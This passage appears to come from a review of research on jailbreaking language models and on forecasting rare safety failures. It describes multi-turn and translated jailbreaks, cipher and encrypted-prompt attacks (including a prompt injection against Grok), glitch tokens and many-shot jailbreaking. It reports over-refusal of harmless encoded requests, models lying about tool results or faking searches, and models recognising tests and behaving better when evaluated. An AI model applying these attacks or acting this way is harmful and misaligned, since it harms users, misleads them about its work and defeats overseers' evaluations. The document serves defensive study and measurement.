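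*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, reports that this study found low-resource languages remain more vulnerable. That is roughly right for plain requests to the open models, but it omits that the pattern reversed under jailbreaks.

Spreading a request over a conversation can matter more than translating it. Marx and Dunaiski replayed 55 conversations from a collection of successful jailbreaks, each of which builds up to a harmful request over several turns. On average these succeeded 72.7% of the time in English, 62.3% in Swahili and 45.7% in Xhosa, so translation made the attack weaker. When native speakers corrected the translations and adapted to the models' replies, the rate for Xhosa rose to 58.0%. The rate for English also rose, to 88.1%, with nothing to translate, so a good part of the gain probably came from having a person adapt the conversation.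 Marx and Dunaiski conclude instead that translation quality is the critical factor.

Developers' published tests may not cover these conditions. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a technical report released with the model in 2026, reports a test of single harmful requests in seven languages. The model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests without a system prompt or the usual production safeguards. None of the seven languages is low-resource, so the test doesn't measure whether the model is weaker in Swahili or Zulu.

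### Encoded and encrypted text

An encoding or cipher replaces the characters of a text according to a rule. Models learn many such rules from the web, but safety training examples rarely use them.

Developers can block a particular encoding fairly quickly. One encoding worked on 34% of requests when Wei and colleagues tried it on GPT-4, but on only one of 520 when Yong and colleagues tested the June 2023 version. The two studies used different requests, but Yong and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added protection in between. *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* reported in August 2023 that GPT-4 could converse in ciphers that most other models of the time couldn't follow. Because the number of possible ciphers is unlimited, blocking the known ones still leaves many that attackers could use.

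Attackers still use ciphers, which made up most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tried on Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks in that collection came from experienced red-teamers who had been attacking deployed safeguards. The models lost more accuracy with jailbreaks that added more text to the prompt. Averaged over all the models and jailbreaks, they lost 21.8% of their normal accuracy on the test that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on a test of mostly factual recall. Jailbreaks therefore reduce accuracy less for an attacker who wants a fact than for one who needs a problem worked out.

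A cipher can also be too easy to work as a jailbreak. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* reports that when the text is only lightly scrambled, models read the harmful request and refuse it. Failures start above a level of difficulty that differs from model to model. There must also be an upper limit, where the model can no longer read the text, so a test will find the failure only if its cipher falls between the two limits. Some models wrote their refusals in cipher and complied only when the researchers added a known jailbreak.

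High refusal rates on encoded requests can be misleading, because a model may refuse harmless requests just as often. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters by sending harmful and harmless requests through the same encodings. In plain text, Llama 3.1 8B refused 92% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones. Under one character-substitution encoding, it refused 99% of both, so it had stopped telling them apart. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 91% of harmful requests under the same encoding but only 30% of harmless ones. A benchmark that sends only harmful requests would make the two models look about equally safe.

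Llama refused nearly all the harmful requests under the first substitution but just 59% under the second. As a control, Zhang and colleagues also sent ordinary, readable text inside the instructions that usually announce an encoding. For two of the four models, those instructions blurred the difference between harmful and harmless requests more than the strange characters did. Without this control, researchers could easily blame the wrong part of the prompt.

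All these attacks require the model to decode the text itself, but many AI systems can now run code to do it. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* describes an attack, made public in August 2026, that uses properly encrypted text. A filter can't read the text, but the AI system can decrypt it with its own tools, and then tends to trust the result more than the same words in a prompt. On xAI's chatbot Grok, the encrypted text came from a web page and led to leaked chat histories, so that case was a prompt injection. On Google's Gemini, the researchers entered the text directly and obtained restricted content, which makes that case a jailbreak.

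According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, Adversa reported the problem to xAI on 3 June and tried again twice in August without a response. The attack still worked on Grok when Adversa published it. Google's disclosure programme doesn't accept jailbreaks, yet the attack had become less successful on Gemini by August. The researchers don't know whether a filter, the model or both had changed. SecurityWeek gives no success rates, and Adversa sells AI security, so the report is better evidence that the weakness exists than of how often it can be exploited.

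Researchers are also trying encoded requests on models that accept images, where errors in the test can again make a model look safe. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) tested eleven encodings on such models. For one encoding, the AI system meant to encode the requests refused a substantial minority of them. Those test prompts contained a refusal instead of the attack, so they could only count as failed attacks.

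### Tokens that the model hardly saw in training

Before a language model processes a text, a tokeniser splits it into tokens. Developers usually build the tokeniser's vocabulary, the set of possible tokens, by byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with single bytes, which for English text are single characters. It finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, merges them into a new piece, adds it to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, so common words end up as one token and rare words as several.

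Developers build a model's vocabulary before they train the model, often from different text. Suppose someone has posted 100,000 messages on a book forum as "MarginaliaMoth". If the tokeniser's sample includes the forum, the whole name may become a token. If the developers then leave the forum out of the model's training data, the vocabulary contains a token that never appears in training. The tokeniser also builds long tokens by merging shorter ones, so a fragment such as "MarginaliaMo" may stay in the vocabulary even though hardly any text uses it.

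A model represents each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. In many models, training adjusts a token's input embedding only when the token appears in the text. If a token never appears, its embedding keeps its arbitrary starting values, or shrinks towards zero if the training method steadily reduces unused weights. When a prompt later contains that token, the network receives numbers that training never gave any meaning.

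Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, worked out how to find such tokens from the weights alone, without seeing the training data. Where a model has separate input embeddings, they calculated the length of each one,

‖e(i)‖ = √(Σ e(i,k)²),

where e(i,k) is the k-th number in the embedding of token i. The shortest embeddings are the most suspicious.

Some models use the same numbers to read tokens and to score possible next tokens, and those need a different test. At every step, training pushes down the scores of all tokens that were not the correct next one. Tokens that are never correct get pushed in much the same direction each time, so their embeddings come to point the same way. Land and Bartolo averaged the embeddings of tokens known to be unused, called the average u, and calculated

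1 − (e(i) · u) / (‖e(i)‖ ‖u‖).

This is close to zero when the embedding of token i points the same way as u.

They then took the most suspicious 2% of tokens and prompted the model to repeat each one. If the model gave the token less than a 1% chance in every prompt, they counted it as under-trained. In most models, this confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained. For OLMo 7B, an open model, they confirmed 175 of the 993 shortlisted tokens, and testing all 49,575 tokens raised the total only to 191. Testers can rarely list the conditions that training skipped, but here they can find most of the under-trained tokens by testing 2% of the vocabulary.

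The number of under-trained tokens depends heavily on the training text. GPT-NeoX 20B, whose tokeniser and model were trained on the same dataset, had 10 confirmed under-trained tokens. OLMo, which uses essentially the same tokeniser but different training data, had more than 170.

Land and Bartolo mention that under-trained tokens, which models can fail to repeat, might also help someone get around safeguards, but they did not test this. *GlitchPatch* (2026) tested it on three open models, giving each one 1,000 harmful prompts that all contained an under-trained token. The share of unsafe answers was 30.9% for Mistral-7B, 22.1% for Qwen3.8-27B and 17.3% for Llama 3.1 70B.

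The comparison doesn't include the same prompts without the token, so these rates don't show how much harm the token caused. Mistral-7B is lenient even without it. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, one version of the model refused only 38% of harmful requests in plain text. Repairing the tokens gives better evidence of their effect. The repair splits the affected text into other tokens without changing the model's weights, and it cut the average unsafe rate from 23.4% to 6.1%. If nothing else about the prompts changed, the tokens accounted for roughly 17 percentage points. That makes them a safety problem in these models, though on average more than three-quarters of the prompts drew no unsafe response even before the repair.

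Well-trained tokens can also form an unusual input if someone splits an ordinary sentence in a way the tokeniser never would. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) tested this on safeguard classifiers and found that Google's ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful requests, but it attributed the misses to ShieldGemma's general leniency towards such requests. A person typing into a chatbot can't choose how the tokeniser splits the text, so this condition mainly concerns models that people run themselves.

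### Very long prompts

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Some models now have windows of one or two million tokens, enough to hold several novels. Training on inputs that long is expensive, and no set of safety examples could cover more than a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

Models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. Many-shot jailbreaking exploits this by filling the prompt with examples of an assistant that complies with harmful requests, until the model continues the pattern. Anil and colleagues described it in 2024 and found it in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Meta. They also found a regularity, which *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced on Llama 3.1 8B. If P(n) is the probability of a given harmful reply after n examples, then roughly

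−ln P(n) = C × n^(−α),

where C and α are positive numbers that researchers estimate for each model and type of request. This is a power law, but in the negative logarithm of the probability. The success rate itself follows a different curve. With the invented values C = 10 and α = 0.5, every fourfold increase in examples halves −ln P:

| Examples in the prompt | −ln P | Probability of the harmful reply |
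| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 4 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 16 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 64 | 1.25 | 29% |
| 256 | 0.625 | 54% |

A tester who stopped at four examples and counted harmful replies would see almost none. Measuring the probability of a harmful reply instead would let the tester fit the formula to the first few rows and predict the later ones, as long as the pattern holds at greater lengths. The 2025 result confirms the law on a small 2024 model, so it doesn't show how well the attack works on the leading models of 2026.

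Length may also matter when the prompt contains no harmful examples. *Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) studies length separately by surrounding a harmful request with long, harmless text on the same topic.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) measured how often AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools, refused tasks as the amount of text they were given grew. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate for harmful tasks had fallen from about 80% to about 10%, while GPT-4.1-nano's had risen from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast therefore refused harmful tasks far more often than GPT-4.1-nano when prompts were short, but less often at 200,000 tokens. Fewer refusals may not mean more harm, because an agent that no longer refuses a task may also be unable to finish it. Some models with very large context windows had already lost more than half of their performance at 100,000 tokens, on both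 harmful and harmless tasks.

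## How can a small test forecast failures at the scale of deployment?

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 harmful requests and it refuses them all. If each request independently has a chance r of getting a forbidden reply, a run of m trials comes out clean with probability (1 − r)^m. The usual 95% upper bound on r is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − r)^m = 0.05.

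Taking natural logarithms gives m × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is almost exactly −r, so

r ≈ 3/m.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. It may be far lower, but 1,000 trials are too few to show that. Lowering this upper bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. The bound applies only to requests like those in the test.

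A clean result often supports a weaker bound than 3/m, because reviewers can miss a failure that appears only once or twice. OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to audit about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations for kinds of misaligned behaviour that the company wasn't already tracking, and found none. The 3/m rule would put the upper bound on the rate of any such behaviour at one in 233,000. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues more cautiously assumed that the audit would reliably catch only behaviours that appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. A behaviour must appear about 20 times on average for ten appearances to be nearly certain. The clean audit therefore rules out only behaviours more common than about one in 35,000 conversations.

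### Extrapolating from near misses

A refusal is a yes-or-no result, so it doesn't show how close the model came to complying. Jones and colleagues proposed measuring the elicitation probability p of every test query, for instance by sampling many replies, and using the highest values to forecast how high p would get in a larger set of queries.

Their central quantity is Q(n), the threshold that the top 1/n of queries reach:

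P(p ≥ Q(n)) = 1/n.

A test of 1,000 queries gives rough estimates of Q(100) and Q(1,000), but Q(1,000,000) lies beyond anything in it. To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues convert each probability into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

with natural logarithms. As p rises from 0 to 1, ψ rises from minus infinity to infinity, so a straight line through the scores can never forecast a probability above 1.

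Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores. The researchers fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, a share 1/n of queries scores above the threshold ψ(n) that corresponds to Q(n). Substituting gives −log n = aψ(n) + b, and so

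ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The formula printed by Jones and colleagues has log n − b in the bracket, which doesn't follow from their previous line. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, give the correct sign. Converting back to probabilities yields

−log Q(n) = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a).

Since a is negative, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor every time n grows tenfold. Many-shot jailbreaking follows the same kind of power law, with the number of examples in the prompt in place of the number of queries.

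Here is an invented example. In a test, the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the top 1-in-1,000 query has 10^−4. The value of −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, which is a drop of one third, and the forecast repeats that drop at each step:

| Queries | −log Q(n) | Q(n) | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% | Test |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% | Forecast |
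| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 6.5% | Forecast |

These numbers correspond to a ≈ −5.7 and b ≈ −19.5. With the misprinted sign, the forecast for a million queries would be 99.7% instead of 6.5%, so the formula is worth checking before reusing the method.

### Why the line might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has the survival function

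S(x) = 1 − exp(−exp(−(x − μ)/β)),

where μ sets its location and β its spread. Far out in the tail the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−ε) is roughly ε when ε is tiny. That leaves S(x) ≈ exp(−(x − μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β.

Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type largely by analogy. During pretraining, a model's error falls as a power of the compute used, and keeping the worst result from more and more queries is also a sort of optimisation. This is a reason to try a straight-line fit, but it doesn't show that real scores will follow one. Schwarzer and Niekum add that a Gumbel maximum doesn't guarantee a straight line. The largest values from a bell curve also tend to a Gumbel distribution, but the logarithm of the bell curve's survival function falls roughly as −x²/2, which bends away from any straight line.

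### Three ways to state the risk

The simplest measure is worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that a deployment receives. Q(n) forecasts a typical value for this risk, and the actual value can be higher. The formula for repeated tries, which *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also uses for unseen queries, gives about a 63% chance that at least one of n queries has an elicitation probability above Q(n). In the invented example, the worst of a million queries would therefore have an elicitation probability above 6.5% more often than not.

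Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen level, such as 50%. The forecast is 1/n, where n is the value at which Q(n) equals that level. In the example, this is about one query in 2.4 billion. This measure is useful for estimating how often users will come across a jailbreak that works reliably.

Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one forbidden reply when the model answers each query once:

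1 − ∏(1 − p(i)),

where p(i) is the elicitation probability of query i. Averaging the example's curve over all queries gives about 1.33 forbidden replies per million, so a million queries would produce at least one about 74% of the time. The typical worst query contributes only 6.5 percentage points' worth of that, and most of the rest comes from queries that almost always get a refusal.

### How accurate the forecasts were

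Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained without refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The team tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the pretrained versions of both. These models were recent in February 2025 but are now several generations old. The team drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, used them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries, and compared the forecast with the actual worst result.

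Of the forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. The baseline method fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries, so ordinary queries dominate the fit. The table shows each method's average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal baseline |
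| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-query risk, all settings | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency, 1,000 test queries | 0.76 | 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. Since 72% of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of those misses probably involved probabilities too small for the error to matter in practice, because the average error in the probabilities themselves stayed below 0.02.

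A forecast that is too low gives a developer false confidence. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline.

For most of these tests, p was the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate in a single pass. This understates the real risk because the same information can be worded in many ways. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least a million replies in total, and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query's probability of producing the keyword would exceed 50%. However, a keyword is only a rough sign that a reply is useful to an attacker.

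The team also forecast how often system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a chatbot for a particular job, would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question. In a plain-language summary, Jones and colleagues highlight an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. The method's advantage was much smaller on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no test prompt had pushed the probability of a misaligned answer above 50%. On those questions, its error was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the baseline.

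None of the simulated deployments exceeded 500,000 queries, so a forecast for billions depends on the line staying straight for several more orders of magnitude. The set-up was also more favourable than a real deployment, where attackers change their approach when it fails. All 100,000 queries about a substance came from the same model following the same instruction, so the test queries closely resembled the deployment queries.

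### When the test misses a whole kind of failure

A more serious problem arises when deployment includes a kind of query that the test lacks. At Ashby, a test of 1,000 typical questions would probably contain no Latin couplets, while a million real questions would include about 100. The plain questions in the test provide no near misses to extrapolate from.

Schwarzer and Niekum analysed this by splitting the forecast error into parts:

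forecast score − actual worst score = noise + curvature − missing mode + remainder.

The noise term comes from fitting a line to a few random scores. When the line uses ten scores, this term is positive on average for almost any realistic deployment size, so forecasts tend to be too high. This is consistent with Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. It makes the forecast too high if high scores thin out faster than a straight line predicts, and too low if they thin out more slowly.

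The missing-mode term matters when a rare and riskier kind of query appears in deployment but not in the test. It always lowers the forecast, and it can outweigh the safety margin from the noise term. Fitting the line more carefully can't correct this, because the test has no scores from those queries. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that two mixes of traffic can be nearly identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment.

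They then checked the forecasts on 85,601 toxic prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The risk score was the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. For all eleven open models tested, with up to 32 billion parameters, the forecast was too low at one or more deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the true maximum was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend as models grew. However, these forecasts used only 44 test prompts, and the ratios show each model's largest underestimate. With 5,000 test prompts and other scores, such as the length or toxicity of a reply, the average forecast was usually too high.

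### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. Both the forecast and the actual highest scores depend on the model's weights, so training can adjust the weights to shrink the squared difference between them. Without a safeguard, training can correct a forecast that is too low by making the model's near misses worse. In one such run, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of a failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method therefore blocks any part of an update that pushes a risk score up.

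The main language-model test is a game in which the model must not reveal a secret password. Most of the prompts are moderately difficult attempts to extract it, but 0.32% carry a suffix computed specifically to break the model. A test of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment of 891 contains about three. On Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, the training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Ordinary training to lower the leak probability, a statistical correction to the forecast, and the two together each cut it by a factor of less than 6. However, ordinary training lowered the highest leak probability just as much, so the other training made failures easier to forecast without making the model safer than ordinary training did.

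The results on natural prompts are weaker. In the first runs on WildChat, both forecastability training and ordinary training broke the models, which answered mostly in asterisks, and Schwarzer and Niekum don't count those runs as evidence. A gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and the resulting models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. The method also needs deployment-sized training sets that include the rare kind of prompt, and the researchers tested it only on kinds of prompt in those sets. It can therefore make a known type of failure easier to forecast, but developers can't include a kind of prompt they haven't thought of, such as Latin couplets, in the training set.

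### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's deployment simulation, described by Williams and colleagues, avoids part of this problem by taking test prompts from real use. OpenAI samples recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, removes identifying information, and cuts each conversation after a message from the user. The new model then writes the next reply, and an AI grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, with no curve fitting. After release, OpenAI runs the same grader on real traffic to see how close the forecast was.

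The researchers applied this to four models in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and API traffic. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 per 100,000 replies. The rates cover all kinds of users, so they don't separate jailbreaks from other failures.

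| Behaviour | Previous model, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Measured for GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 13.3 | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Lying about tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

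OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. This error is much smaller than that of Jones and colleagues' forecasts, but the task is easier because the behaviours being forecast are common enough to count directly.

A fair baseline is to assume that the new model will behave like the old one. The simulation beat that baseline in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better where behaviour changed, beating the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by a factor of at least 1.5. However, a developer doesn't know before release which categories those will be.

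OpenAI's older method tests new models on difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Over three launches, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 of those changes, and the older method predicted 7. This result is more encouraging because a developer deciding whether to release a model mostly wants to know whether something will get worse.

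The forecasts in the table were finished after the launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published on 5 March, estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with the harassment policy, or 46.6 violations per 100,000. After release, but before looking at the outcomes, the researchers improved the simulation and froze a new set of forecasts in April. For harassment, the new forecast of 36.5 was further from the measured 63.4 than the original.

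The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. To find out why, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own real conversations, so that any remaining difference from production had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the large errors came from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

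It would be reckless to let an untested model act on live systems, but its tools are hard to simulate because their results depend on files and websites that keep changing. For 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers had a second AI model imitate the tools' responses. At first, an AI judge comparing a real session with a simulated one mistook the simulated one for real only 11.6% of the time. When the second model was given the original session, the code and past tool results, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

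Outside researchers can't replay private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public dataset of ChatGPT conversations. Forecasts from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. OpenAI reports that the WildChat forecasts were least accurate for technical and agentic misbehaviour, where current use differs most from how people used ChatGPT in 2023.

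### Tests that the model recognises

All of these forecasts assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. If it refuses harmful requests more often when a prompt looks like a test, even three million clean trials don't bound its failure rate in deployment.

Replayed conversations help because they contain few of the usual signs of a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or an evaluation. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests. Exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name were often enough for the model to recognize a test.

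The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested for alignment, since a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. These remarks appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of tests designed to detect scheming. The last figure makes good behaviour on those tests hard to trust. The simulated conversations avoid most of that problem, although a model could notice a test without writing about it.

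### Failures too rare to replay

OpenAI says deployment simulation can't measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, and presents it as a complement to red teaming rather than a replacement. A failure just below that limit would still happen about 5,000 times in a billion messages. One that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million. Old conversations also contain only the attacks that people tried on the old model, so they won't include jailbreaks invented after the launch.

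Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for this bias. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tries a stepwise method instead. The method starts with random prompts and keeps the fraction that produces the most severe behaviour. It then makes small random changes to those prompts, discarding any change that makes the behaviour less severe than the current cut-off, before raising the cut-off and repeating. If three rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts and a fifth of the final set reaches the target, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

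This method found extremely long replies in models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated their probability, with as few as 200 evaluations. The researchers haven't tried it on jailbreaks. Their starting prompts are strings of tokens generated from random numbers, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often a behaviour occurs in deployment. The method also needs intermediate levels of severity that it can work through one at a time. Ashby's chatbot has none, because it reveals no secrets unless the question is a proper Latin couplet.

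## How is the chance of a rare output measured for one prompt?

Measuring a single prompt's elicitation probability takes so many samples that Jones and colleagues mostly substituted the probability of one fixed sentence. A model can refuse a prompt 100 times in a row and still have a real chance of complying. If ρ is the prompt's elicitation probability, the formula for repeated tries gives the chance of at least one failure in N samples as

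1 − (1 − ρ)^N.

For ρ = 1 in 10,000, this gives:

| Samples | Expected failures | Chance of at least one failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63.2% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

If a model gives a forbidden reply to a prompt once in 10,000 tries on average, a tester who sends the prompt 100 times has about a 99% chance of missing the failure. If users send the same prompt 100,000 times, at least one of them will almost certainly get the forbidden reply.

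### What 10,000 samples reveal

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without any jailbreak wording. They sampled 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1 from five open models. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply.

| Model | One reply at temperature 0 | 10,000 replies at temperature 1 |
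| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had done so for more requests than Qwen.

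As in Nguyen and colleagues' test, false alarms by the AI judge may inflate these counts. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would do so at least once for 63% of requests, even if the model refused every time. But the same judge flagged at least one response for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo 3, so false alarms can't explain most of Llama 3.1 8B's 74% unless the judge wrongly flags Llama's refusals much more often than Olmo's.

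*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found that much of the increase came between small and moderate numbers of samples, and concluded that moderate sampling is often enough to reveal most "practically observable" harmful behaviour. That is sensible advice for testers who can draw only a limited number of samples, but a curve can also level off because the remaining failures are too rare to be likely to appear in that many samples. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, the counts kept rising up to 10,000 samples.

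The formula for repeated tries applies to a single prompt, and using an average success rate over many prompts can give badly wrong answers. Suppose an attack succeeds on 1% of attempts across 100 prompts. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success, trying each one 100 times will produce at least one success on about 63 of them. If one prompt always works and the other 99 never do, the same number of tries will succeed on only one prompt.

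Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this by assuming that the chances for different prompts follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large N, the share of requests that an attack breaks within N tries is then roughly

1 − C × N^(−a),

where C and a depend on the shape of the curve. A small a means that many prompts have a chance close to zero, so success grows slowly. If an attack has broken 60% of requests after 100 tries and a is 0.4, the formula predicts 84% after 1,000.

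Using 100 tries per request, the researchers predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack was worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth. Each try could use a newly generated attack prompt, so the results describe whole attacks rather than single prompts.

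### Why plain sampling is expensive

Seeing a failure once does not measure its probability well. In N samples, the expected number of failures is ρN, and the actual number typically differs from that by about √(ρN). The relative error is therefore about

1/√(ρN).

To measure a probability of one in 10,000 to within about 10%, a tester needs around 100 failures, which takes a million replies. Doing that for all 313 requests would take 313 million replies per model.

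Smaller samples give imprecise estimates. If a tester finds ten failures in 10,000 replies, the 95% confidence interval for ρ runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. If the tester finds no failures, the estimate is zero, whether the true probability is one in a million or one in a trillion.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling is an old statistical method for measuring rare events with fewer samples. The tester makes an altered version of the model in which the failure is common, then samples replies from it. A judge marks each reply x with h(x) = 1 if it is harmful and 0 if not. To correct for the alteration, the tester weights each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

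Let p(x) be the probability of reply x under the original model and q(x) its probability under the altered one. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

ρ = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The second sum is an average over replies from the altered version, so k samples from that version give the estimate

(1/k) × Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x).

The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The tester can therefore calculate the weight exactly by running both models over the same text, but needs access to the token probabilities from each model.

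Suppose Brook's chatbot gives away endings in two ways. It names the murderer in nine of every 100,000 replies and retells the last chapter in one of every 100,000, so ρ is 0.0001. An altered version refuses only half the time:

| Reply | p | q | Weight p/q | Expected number in 100 replies | Total contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refuses | 0.9999 | 0.5 | Not needed | 50 | 0 |
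| Names the murderer | 0.00009 | 0.3 | 0.0003 | 30 | 0.009 |
| Retells the last chapter | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 | 20 | 0.001 |

The contributions add up to 0.01, and dividing by 100 gives 0.0001, the correct answer. A real run would vary a little; with 35 replies that name the murderer and 15 that retell the chapter, for example, the estimate would be 0.0001125. The typical error with 100 samples is about 13%, and plain sampling would need roughly 570,000 replies to match that. In practice, the reduction in samples is much smaller, because it is hard to build an altered version that suits the task this well.

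### When the altered version misses a kind of failure

The method works only if the altered version can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Suppose the altered chatbot retells the last chapter half the time but never names the murderer. Each retelling then has a weight of 0.00002, and the estimate settles at 0.00001, a tenth of the true value. Taking more samples doesn't correct the error, and the tester can't detect it from the results because the estimate looks stable.

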